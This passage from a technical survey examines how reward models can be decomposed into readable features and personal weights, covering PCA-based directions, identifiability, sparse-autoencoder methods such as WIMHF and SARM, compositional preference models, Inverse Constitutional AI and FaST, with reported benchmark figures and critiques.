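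Luo and colleagues also scored each direction separately. With Gemma 2B, direction 9 predicted 96.4% of the choices about humour, compared with 69.0% for the single trained reward. If 100 directions guessed at random on 80 examples, the best would score only about 64%, so luck doesn't explain this result. But direction 9 was also the best predictor of user-friendliness, and direction 12 was the best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. A user who increased the weight on direction 9 to get more humour would probably change user-friendliness as well. For the safety category of another benchmark, the fitted weights were spread fairly evenly over the 100 directions, so no single direction controls safety. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine each direction by hand to see what it captures.

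The directions also depend little on people's preferences. Principal component analysis multiplies each difference vector z by itself (zzᵀ), which gives the same result if the chosen and rejected responses swap places. The labels affect the directions only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts first. The directions therefore mostly describe how responses differ, whether or not anyone cares about those differences.

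Luo and colleagues justify the method with an approximation in which the best reward direction solves the equation that defines principal components, though they caution that the link is not exact. They leave a constant in the approximation unspecified. Its value is −1/4, which would require the data to have negative variance along that direction. Variance can't be negative, so the only solution is a weight vector of zeros. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect principal components to be good reward directions, and the only support for them comes from the experiments.

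Requiring features to be orthogonal is also a poor way to separate criteria. Suppose accuracy and warmth have equal variance across responses and a slight positive correlation. Principal component analysis then gives accuracy plus warmth as the first feature and accuracy minus warmth as the second. These features are unique up to sign, but neither is a criterion that people would name.

When Eldagla and colleagues need separate axes, they apply the same kind of analysis to the differences between individual users' rewards and the population's. They then rotate the axes with varimax, which is designed to give each axis a few large entries and many small ones. These axes reflect disagreements between people rather than variation in the text, but they can change if the sample includes different people.

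### Nonnegative weights

LoRe requires each user's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, but this constraint does not by itself make its features identifiable. LoRe writes the table of everyone's rewards, with a row per response and a column per user, as the product of a matrix of features and a matrix of weights. Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, point out that a factorisation with this constraint on the weights alone is "never identifiable" without further requirements. Eldagla and colleagues imply otherwise when they write that removing the constraint means losing identifiability.

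A counterexample moves two features f₁ and f₂ further apart by replacing f₁ with 1.5f₁ − 0.5f₂ and f₂ with 1.5f₂ − 0.5f₁. A user's weights change from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25), or from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.55, 0.45). These new weights are still nonnegative and sum to one, and every reward is unchanged. Requiring nonnegative weights that sum to one therefore rules out sign changes and rescaling, but a statement such as "this user is 60% feature 1" still depends on an arbitrary choice of how extreme feature 1 is.

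Stronger results exist for nonnegative matrix factorisation, which requires the features as well as the weights to be nonnegative. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) counts a factorisation as identifiable if only the order and scale of the features can vary. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) notes that factorisations aren't identifiable in general, and Vu Thanh and colleagues give a table of whole numbers that factorises in two different ways. However, a factorisation is identifiable if both the features and the weights are "sufficiently scattered".

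*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains this condition geometrically. Each user's weights are a point in the region where no weight is negative, and the points must spread out enough to touch every face of that region. A point touches a face when one of its weights is zero. Vu Thanh and colleagues state that with r features, at least r − 1 users must give each feature zero weight. A model with 32 features would therefore need at least 31 users who are indifferent to any given feature. Separability, an older and stricter condition, requires each feature to have a user who cares only about that feature. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) observes that most datasets do not satisfy separability for both the features and the weights.

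LoRe doesn't meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, because its features can be negative and its weights come from a softmax function, whose outputs are always above zero. A designer could instead add a requirement, such as choosing the features that enclose the smallest volume. These represent the least extreme imaginary users whose blends still cover all the real ones. This gives a unique answer if the weights are sufficiently scattered, but with noisy data the designer has to decide how much a small volume matters compared with a good fit. Another option, which Vu Thanh and colleagues propose, is to keep every score between fixed limits, as with film ratings from 1 to 5. This works if enough of the imaginary users' scores lie exactly at the limits. Their guarantee also assumes a complete table, but people in preference datasets judge only a tiny fraction of the responses.

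Even if one of these requirements produced a unique solution, an imaginary user might still like answers that are accurate, brief and formal. Raising that user's weight would then increase all three qualities at once.

### Sparse weights

Each person may care about only a few criteria. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that this kind of sparsity can be enough to recover shared features, up to their order, sign and scale. They look for features that fit the data perfectly while each task uses as few of them as possible. Mixing the features usually destroys the sparsity. A user who cares only about accuracy has the weights (1, 0) in the original version of the example but (1, −1) in the mixed version.

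The three users in the example are still too few to determine the features. Their original weights, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their new weights, (1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1), both contain four nonzero numbers. They tie because the only user who cares about both criteria values them equally, which makes "accuracy plus warmth" look like a single criterion. The theorem excludes such coincidences by requiring that users who care about the same features weigh them in varied proportions. It also assumes infinitely many tasks.

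Another condition, which is harder for real people to meet, is that every feature must have some users who ignore it, and those users must between them care about all the other features. Suppose everyone cares about accuracy but only some people care about warmth. The model could then add any amount of accuracy to its warmth feature, and almost nobody's weights would become less sparse. The accuracy feature would still be correct, but turning up warmth would also raise or lower accuracy. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that without this condition, some groups of features stay mixed.

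Their experiments used pictures of simple shapes and artificial tasks that each depended on a few properties of the picture. The sparse method recovered these properties even when they were strongly correlated, which principal component analysis would not. But someone still has to choose how strongly to penalise nonzero weights, and held-out accuracy doesn't help with that choice because features that mix several properties predict equally well. Sparse autoencoders use a different kind of sparsity, in which each response, rather than each user, has few active features.

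### Labels for named concepts

A designer can also determine what a feature is by collecting labels for it. In the mixed version of the example, suppose the feature difference between responses A and B is (1, −1), and an annotator rates A as 2 points more accurate. For another pair, with a feature difference of (2, 1), the annotator reports a lead of 1 point. The only weights that fit both reports are (1, −1), so accuracy is the first feature minus the second. With 32 features, this takes at least 32 labelled pairs per concept, and more if the labels are noisy. It also works only if the concept lies within the span of the learned features, which may not include accuracy if no user's choices depended on it.

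*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses labels to fix the scale of a reward rather than to name it. Its model gives each response a mean worth and a standard deviation, but comparisons alone don't determine the zero point or the unit. The added labels give the probability that a response's worth exceeds each of two thresholds. For example, if the probabilities of exceeding 0 and 1 are 84% and 50%, the mean and standard deviation must both be 1. The two thresholds are enough to determine both numbers for every response, but the result depends on how annotators interpret the thresholds.

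Labels for a concept have the same weakness. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting examples of six concepts from identical prompts. For each model, they computed a concept's direction from the difference between the contrasting examples. The two models' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The similarity was 0.95 for creativity, 0.76 for confidence and −0.25 for repetition. Directions from two halves of the same model's examples had a similarity of 0.85 or above, so noise doesn't explain the gap. The negative figure means that a control labelled "repetition" could increase repetition or reduce it, depending on which model wrote the examples.

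Concepts with different names can also have nearly the same direction. Eldagla and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.98 between safety and values in a library of eleven concepts. The library had about as much variety as three or four independent concepts. A designer who anchored one feature to safety and another to values would give users two controls that do almost the same thing.

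## How can features be found in a form people can read?

Labels can tie a learned feature to a named concept, but the designer has to choose the concept first and may not think of everything that sways people. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents WIMHF, a method that needs no list of concepts. It finds ways that paired responses differ, describes each one in a short phrase, and estimates how each relates to people's choices. Movva and colleagues applied it to seven datasets, including LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment. They first removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions, so their results mostly concern taste and opinion.

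### Thirty-two ways in which responses differ

WIMHF first uses an OpenAI model to turn each response, without the prompt, into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. It then subtracts response B's embedding from response A's. The resulting vector e contains information about how the two responses differ, but not in a form people can read.

A sparse autoencoder then rewrites this vector as a combination of a few active features out of a larger set. The set here has 32 features, each with its own direction d in the space of embeddings. The first half of the network computes a value z for every feature, keeps the strongest values and sets the rest to zero. The second half uses the surviving values to rebuild the vector, apart from a constant:

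ê = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Training makes ê as close as possible to e. The network is limited to an average of four active features per pair. This limit applies across a whole batch, so among 100 pairs the network keeps the 400 strongest values, and a pair with many differences can use more than four. Training also requires the first eight features to rebuild the vectors reasonably well on their own, which encourages a mix of broad and fine-grained features.

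The limit on active features discourages features that mix several qualities. In the example of accuracy and warmth, a pair that differs only in warmth has the feature difference (0, 1). If the first feature were accuracy plus warmth, the same pair would have the difference (1, 1) and need two active features instead of one. When most pairs differ in only a few respects, unmixed features therefore tend to rebuild the vectors better. However, two qualities that nearly always occur together can still end up in one feature.

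Most sparse autoencoders do not allow negative feature values, but Movva and colleagues use one that does. A positive value means that response A shows the quality more, a negative value means that response B does, and zero means that the quality does not distinguish them. Without negative values, the network tended to learn each quality twice, once for each response.

Researchers study the inner workings of language models with sparse autoencoders that often have tens of thousands of features. Movva and colleagues chose 32 because larger sets contained more near-duplicates and predicted choices no better. However, they found 72 distinct, describable differences in Community Alignment with 128 features and only 24 with 32, so a short list is easier to read but leaves out differences that people could understand.

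### Putting a feature into words

To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs whose values for that feature are in the top 5% and proposes a phrase describing how the responses differ. The prompt, which Movva and colleagues print in full, requires a concrete attribute and rules out vague phrases such as "is helpful". Running this five times with different pairs gives five candidate descriptions.

A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then tests each candidate description. Given only the description and 300 new pairs in which the feature is active, it labels each pair +1 if the description fits response A better, −1 if it fits response B better, and 0 if it fits neither. The description fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's values. For example, if four pairs have the values 2, 1, −1 and −2 and the model labels them +1, +1, −1 and −1, the fidelity is 0.95. It falls short of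 1 because the labels don't capture how strongly the responses differ. WIMHF keeps the candidate with the highest fidelity, and discards the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

Movva and colleagues ran the same test on two other kinds of feature to find out whether sparsity makes features easier to describe. The table gives averages over the seven datasets.

| Source of the 32 features | Mean fidelity | Features that pass |
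|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 |
| Embedding numbers that vary most | 0.20 | 12.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 |

Principal components did worst, even though the Decomposed Reward Models based on them adapted well in Luo and colleagues' tests, so features that are good for prediction can still be hard to describe.

A description can pass the test even if it fits its feature loosely. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and a description with that correlation accounts for only 3% of the variation in its feature. The mean correlation of 0.33 corresponds to 11%. One feature from LMArena is described as the response refusing the user's request. It is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8% of pairs in the same dataset. If both figures are right, at least 45%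 of the pairs in which the feature is active contain no explicit refusal. Movva and colleagues treat descriptions as a starting point and advise reading examples from across a feature's range.

To check whether the features depend on accidents of training, they also repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset on helpful and harmless answers, with a different random seed and then with a different embedding model. Most of the matched descriptions they print are similar. For instance, the runs with different seeds both found a feature about asking for clarification instead of giving advice. Other matches are looser, such as a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act, which corresponded under the other embedding model to one about short answers without detail. This is modest evidence of stability, because they print only five examples per check and similar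 descriptions don't prove that the features take similar values.

### Differences that a dataset can measure

The procedure up to this point uses no votes. Movva and colleagues call the resulting features "measurable preferences", because votes can reveal preferences only about qualities that differ within a pair. They call the features that predict the votes "expressed preferences".

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the features found depend on where the responses come from. Both gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from many different models, and the features that WIMHF finds there mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages at all. On abortion or religion, for example, one response gives substantive information while the other declines to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model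 prompted for diverse values, and its features concern content, such as luxury, sustainability, or practical steps rather than advice about mindset.

A personal weight near zero may therefore reflect the choice of pairs rather than the person's indifference. WIMHF finds the differences without votes, so a developer can check for this problem before paying anyone to compare responses.

### Preferences that people express

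WIMHF connects features to votes with a separate logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Both z and ℓ are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so raising the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by e^β. Movva and colleagues also report a figure that is easier to interpret, the difference in predicted win rate between pairs where A shows the quality more and pairs where B does, with length held constant.

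The regressions control for length because people in many datasets favour longer responses, and features that only track length would otherwise appear on the list. But each regression tests only one feature, so two features that tend to occur together can both appear to explain the same votes.

Movva and colleagues measured how much the features explain together by fitting one regression on all of them, which amounts to a weighted sum with the same weights for everybody. They scored it by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives A a higher chance of winning in a random comparison that A won than in a random one that B won. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1. For comparison, they fitted a regression on the full embeddings and trained an ordinary reward model from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta.

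| Dataset | 32 sparse features | Full embedding | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The last column shows how much of the reward model's advantage over guessing the sparse features retain. They retain almost all of it on LMArena, which suggests that a short list of qualities explains most of what a small reward model can predict about those votes. They lose most of it on HH-RLHF.

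About two-thirds of the gap in average AUC between the sparse features (0.672) and the reward model (0.766) is between the full embedding and the reward model, so the sparse autoencoder does not cause it. The reward model takes the prompt as input and is trained on the votes, whereas the embedding comes from a frozen model given only the response. Adding the prompt to the embedding made little difference on average. On HH-RLHF, terms that combine prompt and response raised the embedding's AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789. Replacing the embedding's 1,536 unreadable numbers with 32 sparse features lowers the average AUC by only about 0.03, so a better embedding might improve prediction more than a larger set of features.

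### Conflicting preferences and votes against refusals

People in multiple datasets prefer direct answers that stay on topic, and they prefer structured formatting to plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, a response written as prose instead of a list has a win rate 48 percentage points lower.

Other preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Each dataset has its own sparse autoencoder, so Movva and colleagues couldn't compare features directly. They chose twelve general qualities and had GPT-5 mini judge which response showed each one more, in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raise a response's win rate on LMArena and Reddit and lower it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone raises the win rate on LMArena but lowers it on PRISM more than any of the other eleven qualities. Reddit users favour a critical stance that stresses harms, while Community Alignment's annotators reject it.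 Developers often mix such datasets to train one reward model, which then learns from contradictory votes.

These conflicts don't prove that the groups have different tastes, because the prompts, responses and voters all differ between datasets and the analysis can't separate their effects. The Reddit data, for example, compares comments by upvotes, and a joke that suits a discussion thread may be out of place when someone asks a chatbot for help.

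The largest effect on LMArena is a 31-point penalty for refusing a request. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values of this feature and found that one response typically refused a toxic request while the other complied, often with unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly picked the unsafe response. Responses that avoid sexual content lose 14 points, and this effect held even after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, responses that engage with violent or illegal requests lose 14 points. LMArena's visitors type their own prompts and don't get what they asked for when a model refuses, which may explain part of the difference.

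Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to correct the data. They took the LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, swapped the labels so that the refusal counted as the preferred response, and retrained the Llama reward model. They then tested it on RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark on which guessing scores 25%. Without any swaps, the model was right on only 8.9% of the safety items, so it systematically ranked unsafe responses above safe ones. With 1,000 swaps, its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while changes in its accuracy on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, were within the margin of error. The two LMArena releases they used contain about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small set of votes accounts for much of the harm to safety accuracy.

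The repaired model is still not safe. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists open reward models of about 7.5 billion parameters that score between 82% and 98% on the same safety items. The swaps also reverse people's votes. WIMHF showed that people were voting against refusals, but the researchers themselves decided that those votes should count the other way.

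The same swaps change LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's scale, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### The misleading penalty on sustainability

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability lose 34 points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The penalty may therefore not mean that the annotators dislike environmentalism, as a reader of the feature list might conclude.

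The pairs suggest another explanation. In one example from Movva and colleagues, a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response says that sustainability should come first and proposes renting or thrift shopping. Another user, a beginner who wants to build a website, gets advice about web hosts that run on renewable energy. People probably rejected these responses for being irrelevant to the question, and the feature picked up a topic that happened to appear in them.

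The rest of the feature list fits this explanation. Annotators also marked down responses that emphasise community, technology, economics, cultural heritage, luxury, well-being or education. This makes sense if the model that wrote the responses, which was told to express diverse values, kept inserting themes that nobody had asked for. Political attitudes explain it less well, because it is hard to think of an outlook that objects to all of these themes. Attitudes may still play a part, since the size of the sustainability penalty varies with annotators' politics and country. Researchers could separate the two explanations by estimating the penalty only on prompts where the environment is relevant.

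More votes of the same kind wouldn't help, as a small example shows. Suppose a person cares only about relevance, with a weight of 2, and every response that mentions sustainability is 1 point less relevant than its rival. The reward gap is then −2, and the person picks the response that mentions sustainability 12% of the time. A model with no relevance feature but a weight of −2 on sustainability makes the same prediction for every such pair. Now suppose the person asks how to cut their household's emissions, and the response that mentions sustainability is 1 point more relevant. The person would pick it 88% of the time, but the model still predicts 12%.

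The feature in this example has an accurate description and predicts the votes perfectly, but it isn't the person's criterion. If the person saw a weight of −2 on sustainability, they might take it for an opinion they don't hold and raise the weight. The system would then favour responses that mention the environment, whether or not the question calls for it. Similarly, annotators in HH-RLHF marked down responses that express uncertainty, perhaps because they wanted help where help was possible, but a reward model could learn to penalise even justified uncertainty.

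### Sparse features inside the reward model

WIMHF explains a dataset, but not the scores that an individual reward model gives to responses. To explain those scores, Zhang, Shi and colleagues built SARM, a reward model with a sparse autoencoder inside it.

They train a sparse autoencoder on the numbers that an existing language model, Llama 3 8B in the main version, computes halfway through its layers. The training text is 50 million web passages. They use only the numbers at the last token of each sentence, because these are more likely to reflect the meaning of the whole sentence than a prediction of the next word. The autoencoder has 16 features for every number it receives, about 65,000 in all, and at most 192 are active at once.

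The researchers then discard the upper half of the language model, attach the first half of the autoencoder in its place, and freeze it. They add one weight per feature on top, so the reward is again a weighted sum.

Training on about 80,000 comparisons adjusts these weights and the language model's remaining layers, which sit below the autoencoder. Everyone shares the same weights. A developer can list exactly how much each feature raised or lowered any response's score.

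Unlike WIMHF's regressions, this design did not reduce measured performance. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model of nearly twice the size. When Zhang, Shi and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the pretrained features contribute something beyond extra parameters. The score was 71.5 with an autoencoder trained on every token instead of the last one in each sentence.

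The layers below the autoencoder probably help keep the score high, because they can learn from the comparisons and change what reaches the features. But training these layers also makes the features harder to trust. The frozen autoencoder no longer receives the kind of numbers it learned to rebuild, so a feature's meaning may shift.

After SARM was trained, GPT-4o described its features based on texts that activate them, and some of the published examples fit their descriptions poorly. One of the texts for a feature described as ethical considerations is a routine offer to answer further questions. Another feature, described as derogatory and offensive, was active on advice to live frugally and change address often. SARM also has up to 192 active features per response, compared with WIMHF's average of four, so a complete explanation of a score would be too long for most people to read.

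Zhang, Shi and colleagues also tested whether changing one weight has a limited effect. They found the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely moved. But that distribution combines unsafe answers to safety prompts with answers to every other kind of prompt, so the scores of unsafe answers could have risen without visibly changing it. The test therefore doesn't show whether the gap between safe and unsafe answers widened, which is what matters for safety.

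### The cost of learning features separately

In both methods, the sparse autoencoder learns its features from text alone, so errors in people's votes don't affect them. Unlike the reward-feature model, it also doesn't require knowing who cast which vote.

However, a sparse autoencoder learns features that help it rebuild its input, whether or not people care about them. Of the 22 features that WIMHF could describe in LMArena, only 7 had a statistically significant effect on votes. Conversely, a small difference in the text can matter a great deal to people. Two answers that differ only in one wrong date have nearly the same embedding, so the autoencoder may never learn a feature for accuracy. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) argues more generally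 that features learned apart from the reward objective are "not necessarily preference-relevant".

One remedy is to select relevant features afterwards. *SparseRM* (2025) takes an existing sparse autoencoder, picks the features most strongly associated with preferred or rejected responses, and trains a small reward model on them. In a test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods, only four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement is correct, and another concerned concluding or summarising statements. The selected features are associated with the preferred answers but, as with sustainability, may not be the reason for the preference.

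Separate learning works better when the developer already knows what to look for. *SteerRM* (2026) aims to stop reward models from favouring particular formats. It generates pairs of responses that differ only in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the reward model scores a response, without retraining the model. Keeping the content of each pair the same makes the method less likely to select a feature for an accidental association with something else.

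A model can also learn features together with the reward, as the reward-feature model does, but in a form designed to be easier to read. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* studies reward models made of several "experts", small networks that each contribute to the score, and a router that decides how much each expert counts for a given prompt. Training on the comparisons pushes the experts to capture what people care about. In WIMHF and SARM, a feature has the same weight whatever the prompt. The router removes this restriction, so the model could in principle reward a mention of sustainability when the question is about household emissions and penalise it when the question is about evening wear. However, the paper notes that earlier models of this kind left open whether their components are coherent and can be interpreted by people.

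## What changes when the criteria are named first?

WIMHF finds features first and names them afterwards, so a name may fit its feature only loosely. A designer can instead list the criteria first, score every response on each one, and use people's choices only to work out how much each criterion counts. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) calls the result a compositional preference model.

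### A hand-written list and a regression

Go and colleagues wrote 13 criteria, including helpfulness, factuality, readability, relevance and sufficient detail. For each criterion, a language model reads the conversation and a one-line description, then scores the response from 1 to 10. The length of the response serves as a fourteenth feature. The researchers rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fit a logistic regression to people's choices:

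P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ₁(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + … + λ₁₄(r₁₄(A) − r₁₄(B)))

Here r₁ to r₁₄ are the scores, and λ₁ to λ₁₄ are the coefficients. The formula is the same weighted sum as in the reward-feature model, but the features exist before training and the same coefficients apply to everyone, so training only has to find those 14 numbers.

When the criteria are named first, a reader can check why the model prefers a response. In one example from the paper, the question is what a person can create with Java programming. Response A describes Java as a language for writing computer applications, and response B is the single word "Robots". The paper gives GPT-3.5's scores on five criteria.

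| Criterion | Score difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.422 |
| Enough detail | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Helpfulness | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.172 |
| Attention to context | 2.356 | 0.043 | 0.101 |
| Readability | 0 | 0.184 | 0 |

These contributions add up to about 0.93, which on its own gives response A a probability of 0.72.

### Tests of over-optimisation

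Go and colleagues measured over-optimisation, the tendency of best-of-n to favour responses that the reward model overrates. They used an existing reward model in place of people's true preferences, trained new models on its choices, and used each new model to pick the best of n responses. They then checked whether the existing model's scores rose along with the new model's as n grew. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two always rose together.

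In a separate test, each model picked the best of 16 responses, and Claude 2 compared that pick with a random response from the same 16. The models were trained on HH-RLHF or on SHP, a collection of replies to Reddit posts. Flan-T5-XL is an open Google model with 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Rank correlation (HH-RLHF, SHP) | Win rate (HH-RLHF, SHP) |
|---|---|---|
| Named criteria, scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997, 0.981 | 81%, 67% |
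| Named criteria, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 0.926, 0.928 | 74%, 58% |
| Ordinary reward model, built on Flan-T5-XL | 0.665, 0.057 | 59%, 56% |

On SHP, the ordinary model's rising scores were almost unrelated to the stand-in's. The compositional models' scores matched the stand-in's much more closely, probably because 14 coefficients can't fit many quirks of the training data. However, the GPT-3.5 version had an easier test. It chose from at most 16 responses per prompt, because scoring more was too costly, while the other models chose from up to 256.

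The win rates are less convincing. The judge was instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, which closely match four of the named criteria. Splitting the judgement into criteria also seems to have contributed little. The win rate on HH-RLHF was 70.7% with Flan-T5-XL's helpfulness score alone, 75.4% with six criteria and 74.2% with all fourteen, each with a standard error of 3 to 4 points. Most of the advantage over the ordinary model therefore came from having a language model score the responses. Go and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model had too little training data, and a reward model trained on a larger dataset did reach 82.9%.

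### Inverse Constitutional AI: principles from comparisons

The list of criteria can also come from the data. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process and look for the constitution that best reproduces a set of existing choices. Their procedure has five steps:

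1. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering program groups similar principles.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies every remaining principle to every comparison. It records whether the principle favours the first response, favours the second or is irrelevant.
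5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones, and keeps the top few.

The result is a ranked list without weights. A language model predicts new choices from the list and the two responses. This differs from methods that fit a user's weights first and put them into words afterwards.

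Findeis and colleagues tested the procedure on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. GPT-4o already agreed with the majority so often that a constitution couldn't improve its predictions. They therefore reversed every label and derived constitutions from 65 of the reversed comparisons. On 65 others, GPT-4o's agreement with the labels rose from 27% without a constitution to 66% with one, which shows that written principles can override a model's own preferences. But the constitutions predicted the labels less well than simply reversing GPT-4o's original answers, which would have given 73% agreement. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a principle's effect depends on the model using it.

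The evidence for personal constitutions is much weaker. Findeis and colleagues wrote a three-principle constitution for each of two Chatbot Arena visitors, who had made 9 and 12 choices. Each constitution improved predictions of its own visitor's choices but transferred poorly to the other's. Because there were so few choices, the researchers tested the principles on the same comparisons that had produced them, so the improvement could come from overfitting.

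Findeis and colleagues applied the method in the same way to two groups of PRISM participants. One group, whose members were born in the same region, had ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually high, and its constitutions suggest that it liked concise answers. The other group had ranked Llama 2 7B unusually low, and its constitutions often included principles favoring more detail. Findeis and colleagues warn that these principles only correlate with the participants' choices and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

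### Dataset featurization: a list made without votes

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon et al., 2025) generates a list of features without looking at which ones predict choices. GPT-4o compares each text in a collection with five others and proposes features that set it apart. After near-duplicates are removed, GPT-4o marks which features are true of each text, and the program discards those that apply to fewer than 5% of the texts.

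The program then uses a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to select from the remaining features. Given the features that are true of a text, the model computes the probability of each word. The program first adds the feature that makes the texts most probable on average, then the feature that helps most in combination with the first, and so on.

Bravansky and colleagues ran this procedure on preference data, using 1,000 preferred responses from HH-RLHF and 1,000 from SHP. They then followed Go and colleagues' recipe, with GPT-4 as the scorer, and compared their features with the hand-written list. GPT-4 Turbo judged the win rates.

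| Features | Accuracy (HH-RLHF, SHP) | Win rate (HH-RLHF, SHP) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-written | 68.9%, 65.9% | 81%, 56.2% |
| 5 generated | 63.6%, 61.9% | 83%, 65.1% |
| 14 generated | 65.5%, 65.8% | 82%, 68.5% |
| 50 generated | 68.1%, 67.9% | 80%, 55% |

With 14 features each, the generated list matches the hand-written one in accuracy on SHP and is 3.4 points lower on HH-RLHF. With 50 features, the generated list is 2 points more accurate than the hand-written one on SHP but still slightly less accurate on HH-RLHF. The automatic method therefore saves the designer work but gives the user a longer list to read. Accuracy is also a poor predictor of the quality of the responses a model picks. On SHP, the model with 50 features is the most accurate but has the lowest win rate.

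Bravansky and colleagues argue that ignoring the votes keeps biases in human judgement out of the list. However, as with a sparse autoencoder, the features that help reconstruct a text may not matter to people. The procedure also uses only the preferred responses, so it may miss faults that appear mainly in the rejected ones.

### FaST: discovered features with personal weights

Both Go and colleagues and Bravansky and colleagues fit one set of coefficients for everyone. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) combine a generated list of criteria with separate weights for each user. They assume that every user answers the same short questionnaire, with several possible responses to each question.

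GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire, without anyone's answers, then names 20 features and describes the lowest and highest scores for each. The humour scale, for example, runs from completely serious to highly playful. A small language model scores every response on each feature from 1 to 5. FaST averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so a 45% probability of 3 and a 55% probability of 4 are recorded as 3.55.

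Finally, FaST fits the user's 20 weights to the responses they picked. With K responses to a question, the probability of picking response j is

P(j) = e^(r(j)) / (e^(r(1)) + … + e^(r(K)))

where r is the user's weighted sum. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. As in adaptation with the reward-feature model, the problem is convex.

Thonet and colleagues built two datasets. DnD contains 129 situations from a fantasy role-playing game, each with three possible actions, and 10 characters who choose among them. ELIP contains 100 open-ended questions, each with four answers, and 8 users who differ in whether they want simple or expert answers, brief or detailed ones, and a humorous or impersonal tone. They used half of each user's choices for training. The table shows accuracy on test questions when Phi-4-Mini, a small Microsoft model, is either the scorer or the model being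 trained.

| Method | DnD | ELIP |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| User's earlier choices in the prompt | 45.5% | 30.0% |
| Separate ordinary reward model per user | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| Compositional preference model, same 20 features | 66.5% | 72.8% |
| FaST | 69.4% | 75.3% |

FaST needs little data or computing. It kept its accuracy on ELIP with only 16 choices per user. Fitting all eight users' weights took about 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while training eight ordinary reward models took about 50 minutes on a specialised chip. But FaST's accuracy depends on which model does the scoring. With Llama 3.2 3B instead of Phi-4-Mini, it dropped to 63.9% and 71.0%, barely above the ordinary reward model's 62.6% and 70.9%.

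The compositional model in this comparison uses the features that FaST discovered, so the table doesn't show whether discovered features work better than hand-written ones. The comparison also involved no real users. GPT-4o wrote the responses, simulated the users' choices and named the features. The features it names in its own responses probably include those it used to choose between them, whereas a real user may care about a feature that GPT-4o doesn't name.

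### Models trained on ratings of each attribute

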